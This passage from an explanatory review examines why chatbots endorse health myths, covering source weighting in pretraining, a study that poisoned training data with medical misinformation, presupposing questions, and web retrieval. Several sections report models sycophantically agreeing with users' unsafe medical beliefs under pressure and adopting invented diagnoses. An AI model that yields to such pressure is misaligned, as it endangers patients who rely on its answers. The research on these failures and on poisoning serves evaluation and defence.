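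In one corpus, two authors were right at least 80% of the time about every operator, and a third was wrong at least 80% of the time. In the other, each of the three authors was right about only two of the four operators, and these pairs overlapped little. Both corpora also included four more authors whose equations covered only three of the operators, and the model had to predict how these authors would use the fourth.

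With the first corpus, the model gave the true meaning of the fourth operator for the author who had been right about the other three, and the false meaning for the author who had been wrong about them. With the second corpus, its answers showed no clear pattern. It gave the false meaning for the most reliable of the four authors, because the most similar author was wrong about the fourth operator. The researchers deliberately varied how reliability was grouped, so the result is evidence that the grouping caused the difference. But the model was tiny, and real web pages don't carry such clear author labels.

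The small model's internal activity also contained both the true and the false answer, whichever author the equation named. If large models work the same way, post-training would only have to change which answer they pick about fluoride, not teach them new facts.

The hypothesis implies that a model could reject a health myth that few people have rebutted, if the sites promoting it also promote other claims that reliable sources reject. Magnet therapy may be an exception, since none of the three models matched with open corpora denied that it helps arthritis.

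### How a model could learn which sources to favor

If models weigh sources, a newspaper should count for more than a social media post. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Formality is Favored* using 1,000 invented people. For each person, they wrote two contradictory sets of facts, such as two birth dates, and presented each set in five texts of a particular style. They fine-tuned LLaMA 2 on all the texts, then checked which version the model assigned a higher probability. Both versions appeared equally often, so a model that only counted documents would rate each version more probable 50% of the time.

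The model favored the newspaper version over the social media version in 60.7% of cases and over a version in the style of a novel in 63.9%. Scientific reports had a similar advantage, and the model showed little preference between them and newspapers. It favored correctly spelled texts over misspelled ones in 59.5% of cases. Within one family of models, the preference for newspapers grew with model size. These preferences are moderate, and a large enough majority of casual text could presumably outweigh them.

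Li and colleagues then attributed facts to invented newspapers. For some of the people, additional texts without a named source mostly agreed with newspaper A. The model then also favored newspaper A's facts about people without additional texts. When the additional texts agreed with both newspapers equally often, the model favored neither.

Two earlier experiments support this. In *Taken out of context* (2023), two made-up outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, gave contradictory descriptions of chatbots, and fine-tuned models repeated the description from the outlet that other training text had backed more often. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023) found that, in later training, models learned new definitions much more readily from a source whose earlier definitions had been useful.

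Reliability in these experiments means agreement with the rest of the text, so a model could follow the scientific consensus even on a claim that most online text disputes. On most health topics, most online text agrees with experts. The model could learn from those topics that health agencies and journals are good predictors, and then give their answer about fluoride even though most documents on fluoride disagree.

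*Believe It or Not* (2025) reports a result that doesn't fit easily with Li and colleagues' findings. Its experiments implanted false facts in models by fine-tuning them on synthetic documents. Replacing the people and institutions in the documents with famous ones, fictional ones or none at all made little difference to how firmly the models adopted the facts. Replacing technical language with everyday language made the models adopt them somewhat less firmly on some tests. The documents all agreed with one another, whereas Li and colleagues had set sources against each other, so credibility may matter mainly when sources conflict.

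### Consistent falsehoods and repeated ones

Whether a model learns to favor correct answers over errors can depend on the kind of error. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models from scratch on math problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with an error. A model that only reproduced these proportions would give the correct solution 50% of the probability. The correct solution got 59% in a model with 86 million parameters when the errors were random, but it had no advantage at any model size tested when a single false rule produced all the errors.

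With a consistent false rule, the answers depended heavily on how often the rule appeared. When the rule produced 60% of the solutions, the model favored the false solution in 72% of pairs, and when it produced 80%, in 90% of pairs. This is close to what the discourse hypothesis predicts, but these are small models doing math, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial chatbots. With one other type of single-rule error, the models slightly favored the correct solution.

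Random errors are also less likely to become the model's answer because they split their share of the probability. If the correct answer has half the probability and ten different mistakes split the rest evenly, each mistake gets only 5%. Many health myths keep their whole share because people repeat them in the same form. People who promote detox diets, for example, tend to give the same cause and the same cure for many different illnesses.

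van de Sande, Acar and colleagues (2025), in *On Fact and Frequency*, looked for a link between frequency and truth judgments in finished chatbots. They started with false claims about the climate that GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V2 had each correctly called false. They then reworded the claims to sound uncertain, for instance with "may" or "it is believed that", and asked again. In about 25% of cases, the models no longer called the statement false. The researchers also asked each model to estimate, on a scale from 1 to 100, how frequently people make statements of that type.

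Models were less likely to judge a statement false if they rated it as more frequent. For each additional point on the frequency scale, the odds of a verdict other than "false" rose by 7.1% for GPT-4o mini, 2.5% for Llama 3 and 4.9% for DeepSeek-V2. Over ten points, the odds roughly doubled for GPT-4o mini and rose by 28% for Llama 3. Frequency explained only a small part of the variation in the verdicts, especially for Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V2.

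This correlation is weak evidence that frequency causes belief. The models estimated the frequencies themselves, and nobody compared their estimates with counts from any corpus. A statement's wording could also affect both the frequency estimate and the verdict. "It is believed that the climate is not changing" is arguably true, since some people do believe it, and it may also sound like something people often say. The models labeled only about half of the statements of this kind "false", a far smaller share than for the other types.

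### What happened when researchers added false medical text

In an experiment published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, Alber and colleagues added AI-written medical misinformation to training text. NYU Langone, where the team did the work, describes it as a simulated attack on the Pile, an open training corpus. Corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly increased the risk of harmful answers. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, reports a 4.8% increase in harmful completions for prompts designed to provoke them.

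The researchers altered the training text and measured how the answers changed, so their experiment shows that false medical text can cause false medical answers, which TruthfulQA and the correlation with frequency could only suggest. The standard benchmarks for medical models failed to detect the corrupted models.

Even 0.001% of a corpus can be large compared with its text on one medical topic, because most of the corpus has nothing to do with medicine. Dolma has 2.3 trillion tokens, so 0.001% of it would be 23 million. An estimated 46,000 of its documents support a link between vaccines and autism. If an average document has 1,000 tokens, these amount to about 46 million tokens, or 0.002% of the corpus. The false text in the experiment was therefore of roughly the same relative size as the existing support for a famous myth. The same share would far exceed the existing text on an obscure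 topic such as magnet therapy, where all the documents in Dolma that take a side come to about half a million tokens on the same assumption.

The experiment can't show whether the ratio or the number of false documents matters more, because adding false text raises both. To separate the two effects, the researchers would also need to add enough rebuttals to keep the ratio constant as the number of false documents rose.

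### What post-training changes

Post-training raises the probability of answers that graders rate highly. If pretraining gave "yes" a probability of 61% on the fluoride question and the graders always give "yes" low ratings, that probability falls regardless of the support ratio.

Doctors increasingly set the standard for grading health answers. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) describes HealthBench, a test made up of 5,000 health conversations with scoring rubrics that 262 physicians from 60 countries helped write. A rubric lists things an answer should or should not contain. For a question about magnets and arthritis, it might give points for stating that good trials have found no benefit and deduct points for advising the patient to stop taking medication. The points are then added up to give a score.

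HealthBench only tests models, but a developer can use scores from similar rubrics as the reward in post-training, which moves the model's answers toward what the physicians wrote. According to the survey, leading models' average scores doubled within a year, but worst-case performance was about a third lower than the average. Weak points included emergencies and missing context. The doubling could reflect better pretraining as well as post-training. Most health conversations don't involve a popular myth, so a model could score well and still endorse magnet therapy.

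The clearest test would ask a model about the same health myths before and after post-training, with its pretraining unchanged. Anthropic's results on TruthfulQA come close, since scores declined with model size only in the version without the additional training. Alpaca also improved after fine-tuning on true answers, even on a group of specialized subjects excluded from the fine-tuning, including health and nutrition. Both comparisons cover misconceptions in general and don't sort them by popularity online.

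Studies of finished chatbots can't isolate the effect of post-training in this way. *How generative artificial intelligence portrays science* (Volk, Schäfer and colleagues, 2024) reports 40 simulated interviews from October 2023, which put the same 29 questions to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 using five user profiles with different attitudes to science. Both models consistently gave the scientific consensus on COVID-19 vaccination, climate change and astrology, even when the profile expressed little trust in science. Pretraining alone could explain this if most of the text on these subjects agrees with scientists.

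Developers also publish goals for how their models should behave, though only tests can show how closely the models meet them. In the constitution it released for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks for confidence that matches the evidence and sound reasoning, even where this conflicts with the positions of official scientific or government bodies. OpenAI, in the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, asks the assistant to give views attention in proportion to the evidence for them. Under either rule, a model should not change its answer about vaccines merely because an agency has rewritten a web page. A grader who used that page as the reference standard would then mark the model wrong for doing what its developer asked.

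### Where the correction is uneven

If post-training corrects health myths one topic at a time, models should do better on topics that developers worried about. *How much does context affect the accuracy of AI health advice?* (Garg and Fetzer, 2025) tested how well seven models could judge 9,088 public health claims that journalists had rated true or false. Error rates ranged from about 28% for the best models to 44% for the weakest, Microsoft's Phi-4. About 63% of the claims labeled true or false in the source collection were true, so always answering "true" would give an error rate of about 37%, lower than Phi-4's.

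The models were most accurate on claims about COVID-19 and least accurate on claims about general health. Garg and Fetzer suggest that COVID-19 myths prompted heavy moderation and fine-tuning, while other health topics got less attention. This is plausible, but they had no access to the developers' training data, and the many published rebuttals of COVID-19 myths could also have made the models more accurate on that topic.

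The models were also most accurate on text from the CDC and Fox News and least accurate on abstracts from Nature's website. A model that simply favored scientific sources should not do worst on scientific abstracts. The form of the claims probably explains much of the gap. News sites and agencies tend to make short statements with a named source, such as "The CDC says...", whereas an abstract may put several cautious findings in one sentence. Garg and Fetzer noticed in an informal check that the models struggled most with sentences of the second kind. Reading difficulty, as measured by a standard formula, made little difference.

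The researchers also ran tests in 21 languages, using 1,975 nutrition and health claims that British and EU regulators had authorized. Accuracy was about 97% in English and 98% in Portuguese, but about 92% in Korean and 89% in Persian. It was generally lower in languages whose grammar is less similar to that of English.

Comparing a model's answers across languages could reveal the influence of online text, because the evidence on a supplement is the same in Persian and English while the popular view may differ. But all the authorized claims in this test were true, so a model that called every claim "supported" would have scored 100%. The results therefore can't show whether models reject false claims less often in Persian.

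The Persian claims were also machine translations of English regulatory language, and a Persian speaker might phrase them quite differently. Garg and Fetzer checked the translations by having the model translate them back into English, and the meaning survived well, but that check doesn't show whether the wording resembles anything in Persian online discussion.

Models also learn from much less text in Persian than in English, which can make them worse at understanding any Persian sentence, whether or not its claim is disputed. A lower score in Persian could reflect weaker language skills, less post-training in that language or a different balance of opinion online. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to count stances in each language, test both true and false claims, and use undisputed medical facts as a comparison to measure how well the model understands the language.

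## How the wording of a question changes the answer

A chatbot can give the expert answer when asked a neutral question about a health claim, but the popular answer when the question assumes the claim is true. A model's endorsement rate can therefore change when researchers reword the questions.

### Questions that take the claim for granted

The question "How does magnet therapy help arthritis?" presupposes, or takes for granted, that magnet therapy helps. An answer that describes how magnets act on the joints implies that this claim is true without stating it. To reject the claim, the model has to correct the question before answering it.

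Jia and colleagues asked the models about each of their twelve claims both directly and in a question worded as if the claim were true. With the second wording, the general models' supportive answers rose from 10% to 31% (about 15 of 48), and their denials fell from 85% to 54%. Among models with extra medical training, supportive answers rose from 17% to 27%.

All four general models denied that vaccines contain microchips when asked directly, but Alpaca and Flan-T5 gave technical-sounding explanations when asked "How do vaccines contain microchips?" Flan-T5's corpus, C4, contains an estimated one document supporting the claim, so the claim's popularity can't account for Flan-T5's answer. The model more likely gave an explanation because explanations usually follow "how" questions in the training text, whatever the subject.

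Other answers were harder to classify. When asked how chelation therapy (a treatment that removes metals from the body) treats cancer, Alpaca and LLaMA 3.1 Instruct gave answers that suggested it might work and then mentioned the lack of evidence. Graders might disagree about whether such an answer is supportive or neutral.

Models differ widely in how often they accept a false presupposition. In *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High*, Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß (2025) tested this with German questions about politicians appearing at a rival party's conference, such as one about the applause after a speech that a Social Democrat had supposedly given to the Christian Democrats. They chose premises so implausible that they expected people to reject them. GPT-4o accepted the premise in 10% of its answers, Llama 3 8B in 50%, and Mistral 7B in 92%.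 Although the questions were about politics, the result supports the same interpretation as the microchip answers, since hardly anyone online believes that these appearances took place.

GPT-4o did far worse on medical questions that researchers had selected for difficulty. *Cancer-Myth* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected 994 myths about cancer treatment and used language models to write patients' questions that assumed the myths were true. In one, a relative assumes that a man with colorectal cancer will need a colostomy bag for life. The researchers kept questions where a model had failed to correct the myth, and cancer physicians approved 585 of them. GPT-4o fully corrected 5.8% of the false assumptions, and the best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, corrected 27.2%.

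These percentages don't measure how often chatbots fail patients, because the selection removed the questions that models handled well. They do suggest that medical knowledge alone is not enough for a model to correct false presuppositions. On a separate set of real cancer questions, physicians rated GPT-4 Turbo higher on average than the other models and the human social workers, but it corrected only 15.4% of the presuppositions in Cancer-Myth.

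For *MedRedFlag*, Sambara, Mishra and colleagues (2026) collected 1,103 real patient questions from a Reddit forum where verified clinicians give advice. In each case, the clinician had corrected a false assumption in the question instead of answering as asked. The researchers then gave the questions to five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and scored separately whether each answer addressed the false assumption and whether it went on to accommodate it.

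One patient, a 67-year-old woman with diabetes and a red, injured toe, asked how best to take out a splinter. She needed someone to examine the toe urgently. GPT-5 warned her not to remove the splinter herself if the toe was red, then explained how to approach removing it. Sambara and colleagues found that models often answered the original question even after detecting the problem with it. Using a single label per answer would classify such a reply as either a rejection or an endorsement, although it contains both.

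### False claims in clinical and casual language

The style of a claim may also affect whether a model accepts it. In a study published in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models with more than 3.4 million prompts. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, a summary of the study, describes three sets of false claims. The first used real hospital discharge notes, each with one made-up recommendation inserted by physicians. For the second, physicians selected 140 pieces of misinformation from more than 760 posts on public forums. The third consisted of 300 invented clinical scenarios.

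The researchers first gave each model a claim with a base prompt to identify incorrect or fabricated medical information. They then presented the same claim with ten kinds of faulty argument, such as an appeal to popularity or to authority. For every version, the model had to classify whether the text contained misinformation and whether it contained a logical fallacy.

The models accepted the false claim in 50,108 of 158,000 base prompts, or 31.7%, according to HCPLive's *Mapping Medical Misinformation Risks in the Age of Generative AI*. The rate was 46.1% for the altered discharge notes and 8.9% for the social media posts. The reported total of about 3.5 million prompts matches eleven versions of 158,000 cases, with two questions about each. The total is large mainly because of this repetition, and the 8.9% rate is still based on 140 claims.

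The models' acceptance of claims fell from 31.7% to 11.9% when the prompt appealed to popularity with a sentence such as "The following statement is supported by many people" (an example given by Dennstädt in *Medical False Statements*). An appeal to authority, in which an experienced senior clinician endorses the claim, raised acceptance slightly, to 35%, and a warning that ignoring the advice could have serious consequences raised it to 34%. The appeal to authority increased acceptance for the discharge notes and the invented scenarios but made no material difference for the social media posts.

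These differences could come partly from the question at the end of the prompt. In the examples that Science-Based Medicine quotes, the base prompt asks whether a recommendation contains any incorrect information, while the authority prompt asks whether the model considers the statement correct. The models also had to accept or reject each claim and could not express uncertainty.

GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the false claims, while the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 accepted 63.6%. Larger models generally did better. One medical model, MediPhi, accepted none, but only because it declined to give usable answers to almost all the prompts.

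The gap between 8.9% and 46.1% cannot be attributed to style alone, because the forum posts and discharge notes contained different claims. Live Science's *'Rectal garlic insertion for immune support'* incorrectly reports that the researchers presented identical claims in casual and clinical language. The forum posts included advice to insert garlic into the rectum, which is strange enough to arouse suspicion in any style. The discharge notes included advice to avoid citrus fruit before laboratory tests and to drink cold milk for bleeding from an inflamed esophagus. The milk advice is dangerous, but it sounds ordinary. Published rebuttals also exist for popular myths, but not for recommendations made up for an experiment.

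A cleaner test would be to write each claim in both styles, as Li and colleagues did with simple facts about invented people. Their model showed only a moderate preference for the newspaper versions, which suggests that style has a real effect, but probably a smaller one than the fivefold gap between the notes and the posts.

### Why clinical style matters for the discourse hypothesis

The discourse hypothesis doesn't explain the results for the discharge notes very well. Physicians made up the recommendations, so presumably few web pages supported them, although some resemble familiar folk remedies. The models still accepted almost half of them.

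The effect of the appeal to popularity also counts against the idea that models simply defer to the crowd. However, telling a model that many people believe a claim is different from training it on text that supports the claim. Phrases like "everyone says this works" are probably more common in advertising and rumors than in guidelines, so a model could learn from ordinary online text that they tend to accompany false claims. It could still be influenced by the support ratio when the prompt doesn't mention popularity.

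The consensus hypothesis doesn't explain the results either, because experts hold the same position on cold milk and bleeding whether the advice appears in a discharge note or a forum post. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* quotes Eyal Klang, one of the study's senior researchers, as saying that how a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct. His statement is stronger than the comparison supports, because the claims also differed, but the models clearly failed to check many of the recommendations against medical knowledge.

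A third possibility is that models use style as a clue to reliability. Real discharge notes are mostly right, so a model that predicts text well would learn to expect sound advice in them. A pretrained model makes the same inference about the likely author when it continues a patient leaflet differently from a product page. Relying on style usually gives the expert answer, because sound advice mostly comes in clinical language and popular errors in casual language, but it fails when a false claim appears in clinical language, such as when a user pastes text from a supplement company's imitation of a journal abstract.

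A model that relies on a question's style could appear to follow the consensus in a test of neutral questions. To detect this, a researcher would have to vary the style while keeping the claim the same.

### Agreement with the user

Users also tell chatbots what they believe, and a model may agree with them at the expense of accuracy. This tendency, called sycophancy, may appear only after the user objects to an answer. *Testing the Black Box* (2026) warns that factual prompts on common medical topics often get stable answers, possibly from standard safety templates, while real patients express fear, push back and ask follow-up questions.

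*MedPRESS* (Joy and Farhan, 2026) measured how answers change under this kind of pressure. It uses 600 conversations in which a simulated user holds an unsafe belief, such as that it is fine to take two products that both contain acetaminophen. The user's messages become more forceful over five turns. A physician checked the safe position for every case. Running the conversations with 20 models and four sets of instructions produced 240,000 answers. The table shows how often the answers agreed with the unsafe belief.

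| Turn | What the user does | Unsafe agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks the question or states the belief | 5.9% |
| 2 | Cites personal experience | 58.5% |
| 3 | Says that friends or family agree | 39.0% |
| 4 | Cites articles, videos or posts | 73.4% |
| 5 | Demands agreement | 75.7% |

A test that stopped after the first answer would have found these models mostly safe. Because the turns always came in the same order, the experiment can't separate the effect of each kind of pressure from the effect of repeated pressure. The drop at the third turn suggests that the kind of pressure matters too, and it resembles the effect of the appeal to popularity on the models that Omar and colleagues tested. But at that turn noncommittal answers rose to 46.3% and the share that kept to the safe position fell from about 20% to 15%, so the answers did not become safer.

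Instructions to avoid sycophancy reduced unsafe agreement over the five turns from 58.0% to 43.9%. The most resistant model, GPT-5.4 Mini, still agreed in 21.9% of its answers.

*Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) found much lower rates when it tested five models on 500 consumer health questions, each paired with one false claim. The models endorsed the claim in 2.53% of cases when it came with the initial question, and switched to it in 6.99% of cases when the user raised it as an objection after a correct answer.

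Both studies tested GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen2.5-72B. GPT-OSS-120B gave in to 0.4% of objections in the experiment by Ping and colleagues but agreed with the unsafe belief in 34.9% of its answers in MedPRESS. For Qwen2.5-72B, the figures are 9.5% and 65.4%. The studies' designs probably account for most of the difference. Users in Ping and colleagues' experiment objected once to a factual statement, whereas users in Joy and Farhan's study pressed four times for approval of something they wanted to do. Joy and Farhan also counted an answer as unsafe if it supported the belief, even with warnings.

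The effect of even a single objection depended on its wording. A model's odds of giving in were 2.6 times as high when the user claimed to be a physician as when the user was a layperson. Made-up sources increased agreement when they came with the initial question, from 1.99% with no source to 3.08% with several, but reduced it from 8.69% to 5.67% when the user cited them after the model had answered. In their written reasoning, the models assessed the user's claim and evidence at greater length when the sources came after the answer. This may explain the reversal, although such reasoning does not always reliably show how a model reached its answer.

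The type of medical question affected sycophancy more than the choice of model did. Questions about how common a disease is and who is at risk had a sycophancy rate of 16.6%, compared with 1.8% to 5.5% for other categories. Many popular health controversies concern risk, so a test based mainly on treatment questions could underestimate sycophancy on those topics.

A user's insistence can also lead a model to a diagnosis that nobody has ever written about. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026), a simulated patient described a set of symptoms and then insisted three times on a wrong diagnosis without adding any medical information. Across nine models, the patient's belief became the leading diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations. When the disease was invented, such as "Vorliera syndrome", Gemma 3 27B adopted it in 50.0% of conversations, GPT-5.6 Luna in 2.8%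 and Claude Sonnet 5 in none. When the patient proposed a real disease that was close to the right one, GPT-5.6 Luna adopted it in 15.7% of conversations and Claude Sonnet 5 in 10.7%.

Medical training had mixed effects across these studies. MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma, was more resistant than Gemma in both MedPRESS and the diagnosis experiment. But in the study by Omar and colleagues, medically trained models did consistently worse than general ones, according to a journal comment reproduced in University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation*.

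An invented disease has no online discussion from which to calculate a support ratio, so a model's tendency to agree with a user about it must be a separate influence from online discourse. In real conversations the two influences are easy to confuse, because people who believe that fluoride causes cancer have often read it online, and their messages may reveal that belief.

### Training a model to be warm

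Post-training for a friendlier tone can make this agreement more common. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, *Nature*, 2026) used GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style while keeping the facts the same. It then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version.

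The warm models' error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical exam questions and by 8.4 points on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The average increase across all four tests was 7.4 points. It was about 11 points when the user stated a false belief and 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. The paper's abstract gives a higher range of 10 to 30 points.

Fine-tuning can damage a model in other ways, so the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The changes in these models' error rates ranged from a 13-point fall to a 3-point rise, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the warm models' errors. Four of the five warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who relied on those tests could have missed the problem. Instructing a model to be warm,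 without fine-tuning it, had a smaller and less consistent effect.

The warmth training changed neither the pretraining text nor the expert position on any question. A chatbot's endorsement rate can therefore change after an update even if its developer has not added or removed medical text. Ibrahim and colleagues did not sort the questions by popularity, so it is unknown whether warm models move toward popular claims in particular or make more errors of every kind.

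### How to vary and weight the wording

A study of health claims should test each claim in several wordings: a neutral question, a question that presupposes the claim, a statement of the user's belief, and an objection after the first answer. It should also include versions that favor the opposite view, such as "Why doesn't fluoridated water cause cancer?" A model that agrees with the user would change its position between opposing versions, while a model that follows either its training text or the experts would keep the same position.

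Researchers should do the same with accepted claims, for example by having a user insist that the MMR vaccine doesn't prevent measles. Otherwise, a model that contradicts every user would look accurate.

Studies should report results separately for each wording. In MedPRESS, the rate of unsafe agreement averages about 50% over the five turns, but it is 5.9% at the first turn and 75.7% at the last. Testing the discourse hypothesis also requires separate results. If a researcher asks about fluoride neutrally and about microchips with a presupposition, a difference between the answers could come from either the claim or the wording. Researchers should therefore compare the support ratio with endorsement rates for questions of the same form.

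A single overall figure is useful for estimating what users see, provided that it reflects how people really ask. If w is the share of real questions that use a given wording and e is the endorsement rate for that wording, then:

overall endorsement rate = sum over wordings of w × e

*What's Up, Doc?* (2025) estimates that, in a large collection of chatbot conversations, about 23% of the messages asking about treatments were leading questions, and about 33% of the conversations that asked about treatments contained at least one. Some of these questions named a suitable treatment, so a leading question doesn't always contain a false belief.

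Jia and colleagues found rates of 10% for direct questions and 31% for presupposing ones. If 23% of questions are presupposing, the overall rate is 0.77 × 10% + 0.23 × 31%, or about 15%. If both wordings had equal weight, it would be 20.5%. A study that used only leading questions, as an audit in *BMJ Open* deliberately did, would report 31% for the same models.

The share of questions that presuppose a false claim probably differs between claims. Sambara and colleagues found a false assumption in 1,103 of the 33,090 questions they examined from a Reddit forum, or about 3%. This is a minimum, because they excluded cases that lacked context and their search missed some others. People who ask about microchips in vaccines may well presuppose the claim more often than people who ask about a splinter, but none of these studies measured that. Without this measurement, a researcher can report the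 overall rate for a range of shares. For the models that Jia and colleagues tested, the rate would run from about 11% if 3% of questions presuppose the claim to about 20% if half do.

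## What web search adds and which sources it draws on

Web search can give a chatbot newer information than it learned in training, but it can also return a clinic's sales page to a chatbot that would have given the expert answer without searching.

### From the question to the cited answer

The companies behind the main chatbots don't publish in full how their search works, but research systems show the usual steps. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, built one to study disputed questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer.

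The system first turns the user's question into search queries. Wan and colleagues had a model rewrite each question as two opposing statements, such as "Aspartame is safe" and "Aspartame is harmful", and searched Google for both. The two searches returned many of the same pages, so a slanted query doesn't always produce slanted results. The query's wording matters more when only one side uses a term. If a clinic invents a name for its treatment, a search for that name will mostly find the clinic's own pages.

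The search engine then ranks the pages it finds by how well they match the query and by other signals, such as links from other sites. The ranking is not a measure of how strong a page's evidence is. Site owners can design pages to rank higher, a practice called search engine optimization (SEO). Businesses that sell a treatment profit from SEO, while research institutes rarely spend money on it. Commercial pages can therefore rank highly for a treatment that most researchers consider unproven.

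Next, the system selects passages, since whole pages would often be too long. Wan and colleagues took up to 20 results for each statement and divided every page into overlapping stretches of 512 tokens. A small model converted the question and each stretch into lists of numbers, q and w, and the system scored each stretch by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results:

score = q₁w₁ + q₂w₂ + q₃w₃ + …

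The system scored passages by how closely they matched the question and kept the highest-scoring one from each page. The score doesn't measure accuracy. A clinic's page headed "Can stem cells help autism?" could easily outscore a review that covers the same subject in technical terms. The chosen passage may also leave out a warning that appears elsewhere on the page.

In the synthesis step, the model writes an answer from the selected passages. If they disagree, the answer depends on how the model weighs them against one another and against what it learned in training. The system then attaches links to some of the pages. Popularity and commercial effort can affect every step before the citations, even if the model doesn't change.

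### Search engines and models on the same questions

Fernández-Pichel and colleagues compared web results with model answers on the same 150 yes-or-no health questions. An answer counted as correct if it matched current medical practice, as judged by the organizers of the research competition that produced the questions. Results from the four search engines were correct 50% to 70% of the time, but among the pages that gave a clear answer, 80% to 90% were correct. About 10% to 15% of all results gave a wrong answer.

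The researchers also simulated two kinds of user. One accepted the first clear answer, which meant reading about two results on average. The other collected three clear answers and followed the majority, which meant reading about five. The second user made no fewer wrong decisions than the first.

Without search, the language models answered about 80% of the questions correctly and generally did better than both simulated users. Their results varied with the prompt and the set of questions. GPT-4's accuracy fell to 68% on one set of 50 questions, even with a prompt that steered it toward expert sources.

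The researchers then gave five models passages from Google's top results. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, an older OpenAI model, rose from 36% to more than 70% on one set of questions. But on the questions about COVID-19, four of the five models did worse with the passages when the prompt gave no other context. The models already answered most of those questions correctly without the passages, so adding them could help little and could introduce errors. With only 50 questions per set, most of the differences were not statistically significant.

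When the models received three passages, their accuracy rose with the number of correct passages. The models rarely failed when all three were correct, but when none were, accuracy dropped sharply on two of the three sets of questions. The discourse hypothesis predicts this pattern if it is applied to the retrieved passages instead of the training corpus.

But the questions with bad search results may also be harder for the models. Fernández-Pichel and colleagues looked separately at questions that every model got wrong. On the COVID-19 set, only 6% of the top ten search results for those questions were correct, compared with 53% for the whole set. On the newest set, the figures were 4% and 60%. One difficult question was whether evening primrose oil helps treat eczema. GPT-4 answered that some research suggests it may, which contradicts the clinical evidence. A model that fails after reading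 three wrong passages might have failed without them. To show that the passages caused the error, researchers need to change them while keeping the question the same.

### Which documents change the answer

In an early experiment of this kind, Wan and colleagues gave a model two passages that supported opposite answers and recorded which answer it gave. A passage's win rate was the share of these pairings in which the model gave that passage's answer. They then edited the passages and measured how the win rate changed.

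Adding an opening sentence saying the text was about the user's question raised the win rate substantially. Changes that make a text more convincing to people, such as adding scientific references, had little effect or lowered the win rate. The models, which included GPT-4 and LLaMA 2, are now old, and the researchers told them to use only the passages. If newer chatbots behave similarly, a commercial page that repeats a common question word for word is more likely both to reach the model and to influence its answer.

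The passages in that experiment did not come with the names of their sources. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested the effect of adding them. They gave 13 open models pairs of tables that disagreed about one fact, such as the nationality of an invented person, and attributed the tables to invented sources. Their measure of a source's influence was:

source preference = P(A with sources named) − P(A without sources)

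P(A) is the probability the model assigns to the answer in table A. If this probability is 50% without sources and 60% when table A comes from a government agency and table B from a social media user, the preference for the agency is 10 percentage points.

Overall, the models favored government agencies most, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. They also favored newspapers with higher circulation and accounts with more followers, so a source's popularity affected the answers even when it was not evidence about the fact itself.

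Repetition could reverse these preferences. When two social media users gave the same answer in separate tables, all 13 models favored it over the government's answer, and the source preference moved by an average of 34 points. When one table listed both users as its sources, the models still favored the government's answer, and the preference moved by only 6 points. Showing a single user's table twice moved it by 30 points. The models were therefore responding mostly to repeated text rather than to the number of people who agreed.

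On the web, a press release can appear on dozens of sites, and a system that retrieves several copies shows the model the same kind of repetition. DeVerna and colleagues warn that coordinated AI agents can also make a health claim appear to have many independent supporters. Schuster and colleagues found that telling the models to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough. Training one small model further and also instructing it to consider credibility reduced the effect by up to 79.2%.

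Both versions of each fact in this experiment were equally plausible, and the models had learned nothing about the invented people. Repetition might sway a model less on a familiar health claim. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond when they should be able to recognize that the documents are wrong. They took 203 questions that compare treatments and the reports of clinical trials that experts had used to answer them. Throughout the questions and reports, they replaced the real treatment with a made-up word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object or a toxic substance. A model might read, for example, that heroin or a bowling ball had improved patients' health.

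The nine models often chose "uncertain" for these altered questions when they weren't given the trial reports, but with the reports they mostly gave the answer that had been correct for the original treatment. A prompt that encouraged skepticism helped only a little. Even then, each model chose "uncertain" on average less than 13 percentage points more often for the altered treatments than for the real ones. For toxic substances, up to 80% of the written reasoning showed no sign that anything was wrong. One model's written reasoning included the suggestion that "SIM card" might refer to a flat, absorbable material.

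In Qwen 2.5, a small open model, the internal representation of the word "toaster" resembled that of a real treatment after about six mentions in the altered reports. Random medical sentences containing the word did not have this effect.

The researchers asked the models to compare treatments using the trial reports, so the task partly required following the reports. Mo and colleagues accept that models should normally follow the documents they receive. Doing so lets a chatbot replace outdated advice with a new guideline. The experiment still shows that knowledge from training may not protect a chatbot from a false document, especially one written like a clinical trial. Because the researchers changed only the name of the treatment, differences in difficulty can't explain the result, though they might explain the result of the comparison by Fernández-Pichel and colleagues.

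### Which sites chatbots cite

Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) describes a study in which researchers asked six chatbots about stem cells as a treatment for Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy. Health sciences professor Jeremy Snyder led the study, which appeared in *Connections Digital Health & AI*, a BMJ journal. The questions included "Are stem cells good for autism?" and "Can stem cells cure Alzheimer's disease?" The team ran 540 queries from London, Montreal, New York, Paris and Toronto and collected 5,025 links, or about nine per query.

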